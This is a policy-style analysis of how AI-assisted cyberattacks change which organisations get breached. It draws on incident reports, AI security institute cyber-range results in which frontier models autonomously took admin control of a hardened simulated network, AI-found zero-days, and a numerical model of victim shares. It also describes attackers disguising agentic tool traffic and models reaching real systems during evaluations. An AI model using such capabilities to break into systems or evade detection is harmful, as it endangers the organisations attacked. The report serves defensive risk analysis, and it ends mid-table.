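Investigators on the victim's side can rarely tell AI's work from a person's. They recognise an agentic attack by bursts of rapid requests and sometimes by the word "artex" in the traffic. The FBI warns that attackers can alter the labels their tools send. A slow, quiet attack with AI would show none of these signs, and investigators would count it as human work. AI-assisted attacks therefore appear noisy partly because of how investigators identify them. NCSC cautions that future frameworks may prioritise stealth, and Amazon executives say that attackers can already blend in even when their tools leave traces, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex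 and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*.

Attacks that combine AI and human work are easy to misclassify. *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking*, by the security company Deepwatch, describes a case in which an AI agent mapped the targets and looked for flaws but could not get past login barriers. The attacker then used its findings to break in by hand through other systems and steal data. An investigator who saw only the successful entry would have attributed it to a human and might never have learned that AI had helped the attacker find the way in.

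The choice of which cases to publish also biases the evidence. AWS's post recommends several AWS security products, and McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, which sells tools to detect the attacks they describe as growing explosively. Their facts may still be right, but both companies have reason to publish cases in which a customer could have done something about the attack. Journalists prefer well-known victims, so a dental practice that loses its records to an AI agent is unlikely to make international news. This bias makes broadening look stronger than it is. The bias from careless attackers has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which is larger.

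Martin's September article describes evidence that avoids some of these problems. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems. No criminal was involved, so criminals' level of skill can't explain the results. In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so capable models also use easy methods when these are available. The incidents support the claim about methods more than the one about victims, since the models weren't choosing targets for profit.

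### Which outcome the cases favour

The earlier best guess was that weakly protected organisations made up about 82% of victims before the recent rise. If they make up more than 82% of the extra victims, breaches are becoming more concentrated among them, and if they make up less, breaches are broadening. Suppose AI adds 50 victims to every 100. If 95% of the extra victims are weakly protected, the overall share rises to 86%, and if 70% are, it falls to 78%.

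The FortiGate campaign probably meets the threshold. All its victims had a serious gap in a basic security measure, and the attacker gave up on hardened networks. For unskilled criminals who attack whatever they can find, this is fairly strong evidence that breaches are concentrated among poorly defended organisations, though it comes from one campaign. The spying campaign is evidence against this, but its targets would have interested the same group without AI.

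The attacks of autumn 2026 matter most because they are the most numerous and involve the newest tools, but they are also the hardest to interpret. NCSC's account is consistent with either 95% or 70% of the victims being weakly protected. The prominent victims and the exhaustive search suggest that the share could be closer to 70%. It could also be higher, because cheap tools should allow people with little skill to carry out many more attacks like FortiGate, most of which never become public.

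Together, the cases are weak evidence for concentration. Someone who initially thought concentration and broadening equally likely might reasonably move to about 60% for concentration, but one good dataset could reverse that. Such data may well exist, because Artex operators leave logs. A few hundred logs covering both failed and successful attempts, with some measure of each target's defences, would be more useful than any number of further case reports.

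## Attacks that basic security does not stop

Basic security does little against a flaw that has no patch, an attacker who exploits a flaw within hours of its patch being released, a breach at a supplier, or a caller who persuades the help desk to reset an account. Even well protected organisations are exposed to all four. If AI makes such attacks much more common, these organisations will make up a larger share of victims, and the 60% estimate of the chance that breaches concentrate among poorly protected organisations will be too high.

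### Zero-days found by AI

Zero-days used to be expensive because finding one could take a specialist months or years. In RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, Aybars Tuncdogan puts the price of a working exploit for an undisclosed browser flaw at between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars. Few criminals would spend that much to get into an ordinary company. Tuncdogan also cites RAND research in which zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after discovery.

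AI has made these flaws much easier to find. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, helped identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier test with a Claude Opus model had found 22, of which 14 were high-severity. Tuncdogan notes that nobody disclosed the severity of the 271, so it is unclear how many an attacker could have used. According to *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, Mythos has found thousands of serious flaws, including some in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic says Mythos can also turn zero-days into working exploits by itself.

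Software makers are fixing far more flaws as a result. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in October 2026, according to Martin's account of Horne's November speech. Large technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update.

It is hard to confirm that attackers have used a zero-day found by AI, because the victim's network shows how they used the flaw but not how they learned of it. Confirmed cases could therefore be rare even if the practice were common. In one possible case, in October 2026, somebody was trying to exploit two flaws in the programming language PHP days before the patches came out.

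### An average of minus seven days

Mandiant estimates that exploitation now begins seven days before the patch on average. To calculate such a figure, an analyst counts the days from the patch to the first known exploitation for each flaw that attackers have exploited, then averages the results. The count is negative if exploitation came first.

Prompt patching can still help when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative, because a few extreme cases can pull the average below zero. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, one of them 97 days before its patch and the other nine 3 days after theirs. The average is (−97 + 9 × 3) ÷ 10 = −7 days, but a company that installed every patch within two days would have been safe from nine of the ten.

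The average also gives every exploited flaw the same weight, whether attackers used it against one organisation or a thousand, and it leaves out flaws that nobody exploited. It uses the date of the first attack, which may be the work of a single spying group with a handful of targets. In the SAP case, more groups started using the flaw after the patch than had used it before. The share of exploitation *breaches* that happen before the patch would be a more useful measure of how often prompt patching fails.

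The estimate shows that patching already could not stop some attackers, but it can't show what Mythos and its successors have changed, because Mandiant's investigations cover 2025.

### The shrinking patch window

A company that installs every patch within 30 days was well protected when attackers took months to build an exploit. Verizon says they now sometimes take only hours. When they do, the company is no longer well protected, even though it patches as quickly as before.

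Suppose 1,000 firms use the same software. When a patch comes out, 50 install it after one day, 250 after 7 days, 300 after 30 days and 400 after 90 days. By the old standard, only the last group is slow. The table shows how that group's share of victims depends on when a working exploit appears. It covers two cases, one where attackers hit every unpatched firm at once and one where a firm's risk grows with each day it stays unpatched.

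| Exploit appears after | Firms still unpatched | Slow firms' share: all hit at once | Slow firms' share: risk grows daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 400 | 100% | 100% |
| 14 days | 700 | 57% | 86% |
| 2 days | 950 | 42% | 78% |

Faster exploits broaden the range of victims in both versions. The effect is weaker when risk grows daily because the slow firms are exposed for longer. If the exploit appears after two days, the slow firms are exposed for 88 days, the 30-day firms for 28 and the 7-day firms for 5.

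A fair test of the claim about victims has to define weak protection before looking at the victims. If we reclassify every firm that misses the two-day deadline as weakly protected, all the victims will be weakly protected however fast the attack, and no evidence could count against the claim.

Official patching standards are getting stricter. The British government's survey uses a 14-day standard, but in December 2026 NCSC asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Verizon's figures for the first week after detection suggest that hardly any organisation meets the newer standard across its whole network.

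### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, which runs about 70% of websites, had two flaws for more than a decade that the press later called PHP2Shell. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had noticed worrying bugs in 2024, but PHP's maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif built working exploits with AI's help. After the team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, the largest web hosts got fixes before the public release on 21 October.

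*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers first tried to use the PHP2Shell flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches. Whittaker suggests that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Attackers would have discovered the zero-day themselves only in the second case, and they may have done so without AI.

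Exploitation attempts surged when few PHP services had been patched. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) gives figures from the scanning company Censys for 22 October, the day after the fix was released. About 41 million internet-facing PHP services were running affected versions, and about 1 million (just over 2%) were running a fixed one. A company with a 14-day patching policy could have waited until 4 November and still complied. If a reliable exploit had spread on 22 October, the victims would have been close to a random sample of PHP users, apart from customers of the hosts that got the fixes early.

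No such exploit spread. Greig's sources said most publicly available exploits worked only in laboratory conditions, because a standard protection that randomises the layout of a computer's memory stopped them elsewhere. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. Banks in Japan still went offline.

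SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that, as of 26 October, no successful attack on a real organisation was publicly known. Attackers had succeeded 35 times against a researcher's decoy servers, which he had deliberately made easy to exploit. One set of decoys had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, and the pace was still rising. Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the statement because it could not confirm the link. Sophos, another security company, also retracted a report of successful exploitation.

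The PHP case would count as −4 days in an average like Mandiant's if the analyst treated an attempt as exploitation. It would help keep the average negative even though the case had no known victims.

In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. The alarm was reasonable given what people knew on 21 October. Defenders had not patched quickly enough to be safe, but the flaws were hard to exploit, which gave them more time. Two security companies, VulnCheck and Trail of Bits, have since said they can get past the memory protection, and attackers have a scanner that finds unpatched servers. In October, the flaws could have led to breaches at a wider range of organisations. If criminals get a reliable exploit months after the patch, breaches could instead be concentrated among organisations that patch slowly, because they will be most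 of the remaining targets.

### Breaches that come through a supplier

An organisation's own security can't protect data it has handed to a supplier. Third parties played some part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report. That was 60% more than a year earlier, which implies an earlier share of about 30%.

Only 5% of Mandiant's cases began with a third party, meaning that attackers got into one organisation's accounts or infrastructure and used that access to reach others. Verizon's 48% covers breaches with any third-party involvement. Verizon's four named entry routes account for 66% of breaches, so if the two Verizon figures have roughly the same base, at least 14 of the 48 percentage points must overlap with those routes. The 48% is therefore not the share of breaches that the victims were powerless to prevent.

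When attackers come in through a supplier, the customer's own patching and login security make little difference, so weakly protected organisations face about the same risk as well-protected ones (a relative risk close to 1). Their risk may even be lower, since large organisations tend to be better protected and probably use more suppliers.

AI could make suppliers more attractive to attackers, because a thorough search of one supplier's network can give them access to thousands of customers. The supplier may well have neglected basic security. In that case, most of the organisations that lost data would have lost it through the supplier's neglect rather than their own.

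Organisations can limit what each supplier can access, but they can't avoid suppliers altogether. Moving everything back in-house would probably make many small firms easier to breach.

### Why a phone call can defeat good technical controls

Voice phishing was the second most common way into the organisations that Mandiant investigated in 2025. One group, which overlaps with the criminals known as Scattered Spider, phoned help desks, posed as employees and asked for new passwords and changes to multi-factor login. Another group phoned employees and persuaded them to give up their credentials and approve an application it controlled. The victims later received demands for money to keep their stolen data private.

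These attacks can succeed even when the technical controls at such firms work exactly as intended. A help desk has to be able to reset the login of someone who has lost a phone, so a caller who convincingly impersonates an employee can get a reset too. Mandiant points out that automated filters are also less useful against calls than against email, because a live caller can respond to doubts and change the story.

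An attacker needs only one deceptive call to the help desk to succeed. If the help desk correctly refuses 95% of these calls, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent calls will succeed (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Large firms are more exposed because their help-desk staff rarely know the caller, and large firms are also most likely to have good technical controls.

The remedy is a procedure for checking who is calling, such as phoning the employee back on a number already on file or asking a manager to confirm the caller's identity. Such procedures are inexpensive, but they aren't among the core measures of basic security, so a well protected firm may lack them.

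There is less evidence about AI's role in these attacks. Mandiant says attackers increasingly use language models to write personalised messages that build trust with the target, but it doesn't attribute the rise in voice phishing to AI. Each deceptive call has needed a fluent, confident person to make it. AI that could hold such conversations convincingly would remove that limit, and many of the additional victims would be firms with excellent patching.

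### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that AI models try to break into. Its hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate way in, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having stronger controls and no planted route.

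The models began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. They got no human help. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and KBY Technologies give the results:

| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
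| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected the range to withstand attacks for much longer. Both successful models formed and tested hypotheses about the defences and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

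Zero Energy ran automated protection software on its computers, but had no security team and no person or AI responding to alerts. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer can do with the models. The network was small, with no cloud systems and no real users. One of Windows' protections for login details was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended.

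Some of these conditions made the test easier than a real attack, but others may have made it harder. For example, Zero Energy lacked the old systems and forgotten accounts that real networks are full of. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

This ability has developed quickly. In earlier tests, in spring 2026, a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI has described the network in The Last Ones as small and weakly defended, and no publicly released model had completed the attack before April. In about eight months, the best models went from first completing an attack on a weakly defended network to completing every attack on a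 much stronger one.

The low cost affects which firms are worth attacking. In the earlier example of three firms, a successful attack on a small, well protected firm would bring in $5,000. At $168 per attempt, that firm is worth attacking once the chance of success exceeds 3.4%. The real cost would be higher, since $168 covers only the use of the model. Even so, the test is the clearest evidence so far that AI can produce target uplift as well as volume uplift.

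### NCSC's "major step change"

NCSC published its post on a "major step change" in AI's offensive capability on 1 December, the same day as AISI's results. KBY Technologies reports that NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British enterprise networks. NCSC expects the danger to be greatest for those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding government standard. This prediction doesn't cover whether the risk to those networks will grow by a larger factor than the risk to others.

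NCSC also cautions that the test does not prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and says such attacks would probably be detectable. But it thinks any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is likely to be out of date, and it expects open models to gain comparable abilities during 2027.

This timing limits what we can learn from the attacks of autumn 2026. Most Artex users relied on cheap open models, which were months behind the ones that solved Zero Energy. Those attackers may have concentrated on familiar weaknesses partly because their models couldn't do much else, and attackers in 2027 may have more choice.

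Four days after the NCSC's post, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though neither company saw an immediate threat to the public.

### What defenders can do in reply

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Attackers can no longer use the 271 flaws found in Firefox, or those closed by the thousand fixes to Linux, against anyone who installs the updates. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help technology companies and security agencies prepare for such models. If a zero-day that once stayed useful for seven years now lasts only a few months before a defender's model finds it, attackers will have to keep replacing the ones they have.

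Tuncdogan compares the new models to the hacking tools that became widely available in the 2000s. Attackers and serious defenders both adopted those tools, and human skill still mattered on each side. He expects the danger to be greatest before defenders adapt. The comparison is reassuring about the long run, but it is inexact because the older tools mostly automated known techniques, while the models in Zero Energy devised some of their own.

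Defenders are also slower to use AI. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that they can't yet use it as freely as attackers can. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes a victim's server, but a company that lets an agent change its own systems could cause an outage it was trying to prevent. Even so, defenders' discoveries provide the best argument that breaches will become more concentrated, because if software makers find most zero-days first, attackers will be left mainly with known flaws at organisations that patch slowly.

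Once an attacker is inside a network, segmentation and monitoring can limit the damage. Segmentation divides the network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. Monitoring means watching for unusual activity and responding to it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with NCSC, proposes using AI to harden systems, detect threats and automate the response.

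Zero Energy gives some reason to doubt that segmentation is enough by itself. Its designers had separated the corporate, management and research systems, but the models still reached the research systems. Monitoring is more promising because the test did not include it, and an alert team has plenty of time to cut off a model that needs 15 hours.

Many organisations aren't that alert. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, long enough to complete a 15-hour attack more than 20 times. That figure includes spies who work slowly to stay hidden, and a noisy AI agent would probably be noticed sooner. Attackers have also sped up without help from such models. Mandiant saw groups hand their access to a second group in under 30 seconds, so an intrusion that triggers only a minor-looking alert can become a ransomware attack before anyone investigates.

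A firm can patch promptly, require multi-factor login and keep good backups, yet have neither monitoring nor segmentation, which go beyond basic security. If such firms become much easier to breach while monitored ones stay safe, the victims will still be firms that neglected security measures, but those measures will be ones beyond the basics.

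## Calculating how the mix of victims shifts

No published figure shows how far AI shifts the mix of victims, but a simple model can show what the answer depends on. Each input below is labelled *measured* if it comes straight from data, *inferred* if deriving it from data requires an argument, or *assumed* if it is only a plausible guess.

### Two groups of organisations

Imagine 1,000 organisations, 300 weakly protected and 700 well protected. Each has a hazard, which is the average number of breaches it would suffer per year. The hazard is 0.10 for the weakly protected and 0.02 for the well protected. These numbers are assumed to show how the model behaves, and they don't describe any real country.

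If breaches happen independently and at a steady rate, an organisation's chance of suffering at least one in a year is

1 − exp(−hazard).

That gives a weakly protected organisation a 9.5% chance of being breached and a well protected one a 2.0% chance, so weakly protected organisations make up about 67% of victims. The table shows what happens when AI multiplies the hazards.

| Change in hazard | Weakly protected victims | Well protected victims | Weakly protected share |
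|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 13.9 | 67% |
| Both × 5 | 118.0 | 66.6 | 64% |
| Weakly protected × 5, well protected × 1.5 | 118.0 | 20.7 | 85% |
| Weakly protected × 5, well protected × 10 | 118.0 | 126.9 | 48% |

If AI raises every organisation's breach hazard by the same factor, harm does not become more concentrated among weakly protected organisations. With a fivefold increase, they make up about 90 of the 142 extra victims, but their share of all victims falls by three percentage points.

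The weakly protected share of victims falls because an organisation breached twice in a year still counts as one victim, and repeat breaches are most common where the hazard is highest. Multiplying the hazard by five therefore raises a weakly protected organisation's chance of becoming a victim only 4.1-fold, against 4.8-fold for a well protected one. With extremely high hazards, all 1,000 organisations would be victims, and the weakly protected share would be 30%, the same as their share of the population. If we count breaches instead of victims, the total rises from 30 to 150 for weakly protected organisations and from 14 to 70 for well protected ones, so the weakly protected share stays at 68%.

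Saturation also means that the mix of victims can broaden even when the hazard of the weakly protected grows faster than the other group's. If the hazard of the weakly protected grows fivefold, their share of victims falls once the other group's hazard has grown more than about 4.3-fold.

At realistic breach rates, the mix of victims shifts only slightly. If 60% of organisations are weakly protected, with a hazard of 0.045 against 0.015 for the rest, multiplying both hazards by five lowers the weakly protected share of victims from 82% to 81%. The assumed figures fit the earlier best guess of a relative risk of about 3 and an overall breach rate of a few per cent.

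### Adding entry routes

AI could raise the two groups' hazards by different factors because it helps attackers more with some entry routes than with others. Three numbers describe each route:

- *s* is its share of breaches before AI,
- *u* is the factor by which AI multiplies the breaches that begin with it,
- *w* is the share of its victims who belong to the group in question.

The group's new share of all victims is then

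Σ(*s* × *u* × *w*) ÷ Σ(*s* × *u*),

where Σ means adding up over all routes. Out of every 100 breaches before AI, a route with a 20% share accounts for 20. If AI triples them, there are 60, and a fraction *w* of those 60 falls on the group. Adding up the group's breaches and dividing by the new total gives the formula. It works as long as hazards are small enough for saturation not to matter.

The uplift *u* is the factor by which AI changes the number of successful breaches. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) distinguish volume uplift from "efficacy uplift", the factor by which AI changes an attack's chance of success. Multiplying the two gives *u*. In Herley's example of cheaper attacks, the volume uplift was 12 and the efficacy uplift was 0.2, so *u* was 2.4.

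When AI increases breaches through some routes more than others, the mix of routes and the mix of victims change together. Suppose half of all breaches begin with route A, where 90% of victims are weakly protected, and half with route B, where 50% are. The weakly protected then make up 70% of all victims. If AI triples breaches through A and doesn't affect B, A's share of breaches rises to 75% and the weakly protected share of victims rises to 80%. If AI triples breaches through B instead, B's share rises to 75% and the weakly protected share falls to 60%. In general, growth in one route raises a group's share of all victims only if the group makes up a larger share of victims on that route than it does overall.

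Which organisations get breached and how they are breached can still change independently. If weakly protected organisations made up 70% of the victims on each route, the route mix could change completely without changing the mix of victims. The mix of victims could also change while the route mix stayed the same, if AI helped attackers more against one group than the other *within* a route.

AI that helps attackers after the break-in mostly leaves the mix of victims unchanged. If faster movement inside networks doubles the number of completed breaches whatever the entry route, every *u* doubles and the shares stay the same. The exception is when well protected organisations are better at stopping an intruder inside the network, but having the basic measures does not guarantee this.

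### Choosing the inputs

The route shares are measured and come from Verizon's 2026 figures. The calculation excludes the 34% of breaches with no named route, on the assumption that they resemble the remaining 66%.

The formula needs separate shares for known flaws and zero-days, and both have to be inferred. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had used 29% of them on or before the day the flaws were published, though he notes that not all of these were zero-days. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that the security company Flashpoint found more than 80% of the flaws exploited over four years were not zero-days, which implies a zero-day share below 20%. Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* gives a higher figure, reporting that 56.4% of the flaws linked to ransomware first came to light through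 zero-day attacks.

All three figures count flaws, but the formula uses breaches. This report's middle estimate is that zero-days account for 30% of exploitation breaches, which splits Verizon's 31 points for exploited flaws into about 9 for zero-days and 22 for known flaws.

If 60% of organisations are weakly protected, they should make up about 60% of the victims on any route where basic security makes no difference, which is nearly true of zero-days and pretexting. A relative risk of 3 implies that the weakly protected are 82% of victims overall, so their share on the other three routes has to average 88% or 89%. The middle values for that share are therefore 90% for known flaws and credential abuse and 85% for phishing. The low and high values are set in the same way to match relative risks of 1.5 and 5.

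The evidence on stolen credentials conflicts. According to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), 43.9% of the incidents the company handled in 2025 began with a valid account and no multi-factor login, which suggests nearly all victims on this route are weakly protected. But Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* (2026) found that victims had multi-factor login "in some capacity" in 97% of the ransomware attacks that began with compromised credentials. Both can be right if many organisations require multi-factor login for most accounts and attackers find an account without it. Some of those organisations would count as well protected, so 90% may be too high.

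**Uplift.** These values are assumptions, but price data give some basis for them. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) states that the average price criminals paid for ready-made access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 to $439 in the first half of 2026, and attributes the fall to an oversupply of AI agents that automate break-ins. A buyer with a fixed budget could then buy access to 3.25 times as many victims, which suggests an uplift of about 3 for known flaws and credentials, the routes that such agents mainly use. The uplift could easily be lower, because prices also fall when the access sold gets worse, and Flashpoint puts the growth in ransomware at only 45%.

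The middle uplift for zero-days is 2, because most criminals don't yet have the models that are best at finding them. The high value of 10 is for a time when they do. The middle uplift for phishing and pretexting is 1.5, because there is little sign so far that AI has led to many more breaches through either.

Asking experts would not narrow these ranges much. Murray and colleagues compared estimates from nine cybersecurity experts with those from a language model playing five different specialists. At their furthest apart, the two groups' figures for the growth in risk from ransomware against smaller firms differed by more than a factor of ten.

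| Entry route | Share of breaches (points) | Weakly protected share of victims: low / middle / high | Uplift: low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | 22 | 80% / 90% / 95% | 1.5 / 3 / 6 |
| Zero-days | 9 | 40% / 60% / 70% | 1 / 2 / 10 |
| Credential abuse | 13 | 75% / 90% / 95% | 1.5 / 3 / 5 |
| Phishing | 16 | 75% / 85% / 90% | 1 / 1.5 / 3 |
| Pretexting | 6 | 40% / 60% / 70% | 1 / 1.5 / 5 |
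| *Status* | *Measured; split of flaws inferred* | *Inferred* | *Assumed* |

The low values for zero-days and pretexting are below 60% because attackers may save these methods for large organisations, which tend to be better protected. The high values are above 60% because organisations that expose few systems to the internet give attackers fewer places to use a zero-day.

### The results

With the middle values, the 66 points of breaches become

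22 × 3 + 9 × 2 + 13 × 3 + 16 × 1.5 + 6 × 1.5 = 156,

and 131 of the 156 fall on weakly protected organisations, or 84%. The table repeats this for every combination.

| Weakly protected share on each route | Before AI | Low uplift | Middle uplift | High uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 69% | 71% | 71% | 65% |
| Middle | 82% | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| High | 88% | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| *Total breaches, before AI = 1* | *1* | *1.3* | *2.4* | *5.5* |

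The mix of victims shifts slightly in every case. In the middle column, breaches more than double, while the weakly protected organisations' share of victims rises by two percentage points. In the high column, breaches grow more than fivefold and that share falls by two to four points. Uncertainty about who the victims are on each route has a larger effect on the share itself, which differs by 19 to 21 points between the low and high rows. Whether the share rises or falls depends on the pattern of uplift, not on that uncertainty.

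In the middle case, breaches grow 2.4-fold at weakly protected organisations and 2.1-fold at well protected ones. Breaches become more concentrated among weakly protected organisations, but a well protected organisation still faces about twice its previous risk.

The mix of routes changes more than the mix of victims. Among breaches with a named route, the share from known flaws rises from 33% to 42%, and the share from phishing falls from 24% to 15%.

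The mix of victims also has more room to broaden than to concentrate. The formula gives a weighted average of the weakly protected share on each route, so with the middle values the result must stay between 60% and 90%, whatever the uplifts. Starting from 82%, the share can rise by at most 8 points but fall by up to 22.

Murray and colleagues' result looks more like concentration. They built nine models of attacks, each combining the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. In their ransomware models, AI greatly increased the yearly number of successful attacks per attacker on small firms but only modestly increased it for large ones. They call their results illustrative, and the models compare firms by size, which is a poor guide to how well protected they are. The figure for large firms is also doubtful. The estimated overall risk from ransomware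 against them fell with the AI of late 2025, which the researchers believe is partly because the simulated experts gave confidence intervals that were too narrow.

### Where concentration turns into broadening

In the middle case, the weakly protected share of victims returns to 82% when the zero-day uplift reaches 3.6. Above that, breaches spread more broadly across organisations. The uplift for known flaws is 3 in this case, so zero-day breaches would only have to grow slightly faster than breaches through known flaws for this to happen.

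Pretexting has the same effect as zero-days, because basic security does equally little against it. If *z* is the uplift for zero-days and *p* the uplift for pretexting, broadening begins when

9*z* + 6*p* > 42 (approximately).

The middle values give 27. Raising either *z* to 3.6 or *p* to 3.9 gives 42. An AI that can hold a convincing phone conversation could therefore cause broadening even if zero-days stayed fairly rare.

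| Change to the middle case | Zero-day uplift at which broadening begins |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Low / high weakly protected shares on every route | 3.4 / 3.7 |
| Zero-days are 20% / 56% of exploitation breaches | 4.2 / 3.0 |
| Uplift of 6 for known flaws and credentials | 7.9 |
| Uplift of 5 for pretexting | 1.3 |
| Mandiant's route shares | 4.3 |

The Mandiant row uses Mandiant's shares for exploits (with the same 30% for zero-days), stolen credentials, email phishing and voice phishing. Live deception makes up a larger share of Mandiant's cases than of Verizon's. With an uplift of 5 for voice phishing, Mandiant's mix of victims would broaden even if AI produced no extra zero-day breaches.

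The turning point depends more on rows three and four than on row two. Whether weakly protected organisations suffer 80% or 95% of the breaches through known flaws makes little difference, as long as AI doesn't change that share.

That condition is the model's weakest assumption. It requires AI to multiply a route's breaches by the same factor for both groups. The FortiGate attacker gave up on hardened networks, which suggests that the weakly protected share within a route could rise. But exhaustive search and faster exploits also expose well protected organisations, so the share could fall. In the middle case, if the weakly protected share of known-flaw victims fell from 90% to 85% and every uplift stayed the same, the concentration would disappear.

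### Counting losses instead of victims

To get a group's share of losses, multiply its breaches by its average loss per breach.

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* has the best data on losses, covering about 38,000 paid American insurance claims from 2019 to October 2025. The median loss was $38,000 for firms with revenue under $25 million, $96,000 for firms in between and $283,000 for firms above $250 million. Calculating total losses requires the averages, which Verizon withholds, partly to stop language models from spreading them. The averages would show a much wider gap than the medians, because the worst 2.5% of claims exceed $22 million among large firms, 22 times the threshold for small firms.

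Chubb's large American clients, those with revenue of $1 billion or more, had an average claim of about $4.4 million in 2025, up from $2.2 million in 2024 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Small firms' claims averaged $142,000 and stayed stable.

Protection is not the same as size, so the calculation needs another assumption. Suppose that large firms make up 2% of weakly protected victims and 10% of well protected ones, and that all other victims lose as much on average as small firms do. At 2024 prices, the average breach then costs a weakly protected victim $183,000 and a well protected one $348,000. At 2025 prices, it costs them $227,000 and $568,000.

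| Uplift (middle shares on each route) | Weakly protected share of victims | Share of losses, 2024 claim costs | Share of losses, 2025 claim costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 82% | 71% | 65% |
| Low | 84% | 73% | 67% |
| Middle | 84% | 73% | 68% |
| High | 79% | 67% | 61% |

Within each column, losses move in the same direction as victims, but the two can move in opposite directions when the cost per breach also changes. From the first row at 2024 costs to the middle row at 2025 costs, weakly protected organisations' share of victims rises from 82% to 84%, while their share of losses falls from 71% to 68%. The shift therefore looks like concentration when measured by victims but broadening when measured by losses.

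AI may not be the cause of the higher costs. Chubb points to longer business interruptions and more expensive lawsuits. At another insurer, Coalition, the average claim fell by 19% in 2025, to $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance.

Ransom payments in the second quarter of 2026 show the same divergence between typical and total losses. Coveware's *Adverse Cyber Extortions Are More Common Than Commonly Advised* (2026) reports that the average payment rose by 176% to $1.88 million while the median halved to $150,000. A handful of very large payments raised the average, many of them from law firms. A group called Silent Ransom had deceived these firms and then threatened to expose their clients' records. The share of cases involving companies with more than 10,000 employees also rose that quarter, from 14% to 19%, according to Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026), which draws on the same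 caseload.

Losses seem to depend on the route of the breach as well as on the victim. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes extortion splitting into cheap, high-volume attacks on mid-sized firms and costly, targeted attacks on large ones. Akira, a ransomware group that carries out high-volume attacks, exploited a single software flaw to attack record numbers of victims in the summer of 2025, generally demanding smaller ransoms. If breaches through zero-days and pretexting cost five times as much as others, and victims are otherwise alike, weakly protected organisations' share of losses rises from 72% to 74% in the middle case. The turning point for losses is then a zero-day uplift of 3.4, close to the 3.6 for victims.

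Attacks through suppliers could make up a larger share of total losses than of incidents. Software supply chain incidents were only 2% of the claims in Verizon's study, but their median loss of about $253,000 was three times the overall median. The worst 2.5% exceeded $100 million, even with losses capped by insurance policy limits. A customer's own basic security does little against such attacks, so a few large ones could increase well-protected organisations' share of losses in a single year.

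Dollar totals have a drawback too, because they make harm to small firms almost invisible. The worst-hit 2.5% of small firms lost more than 7% of a year's revenue, while the equivalent figure for mid-sized and large firms was no more than 2%. A government worried about bankruptcies might reasonably measure losses relative to revenue, which would shift the measured harm back towards small firms. The claims data also leave out firms without insurance.

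### The inputs that matter most

The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from the middle case, in which the weakly protected share of victims rises from 82% to 84%.

| Input | Middle value | Effect of a plausible change | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
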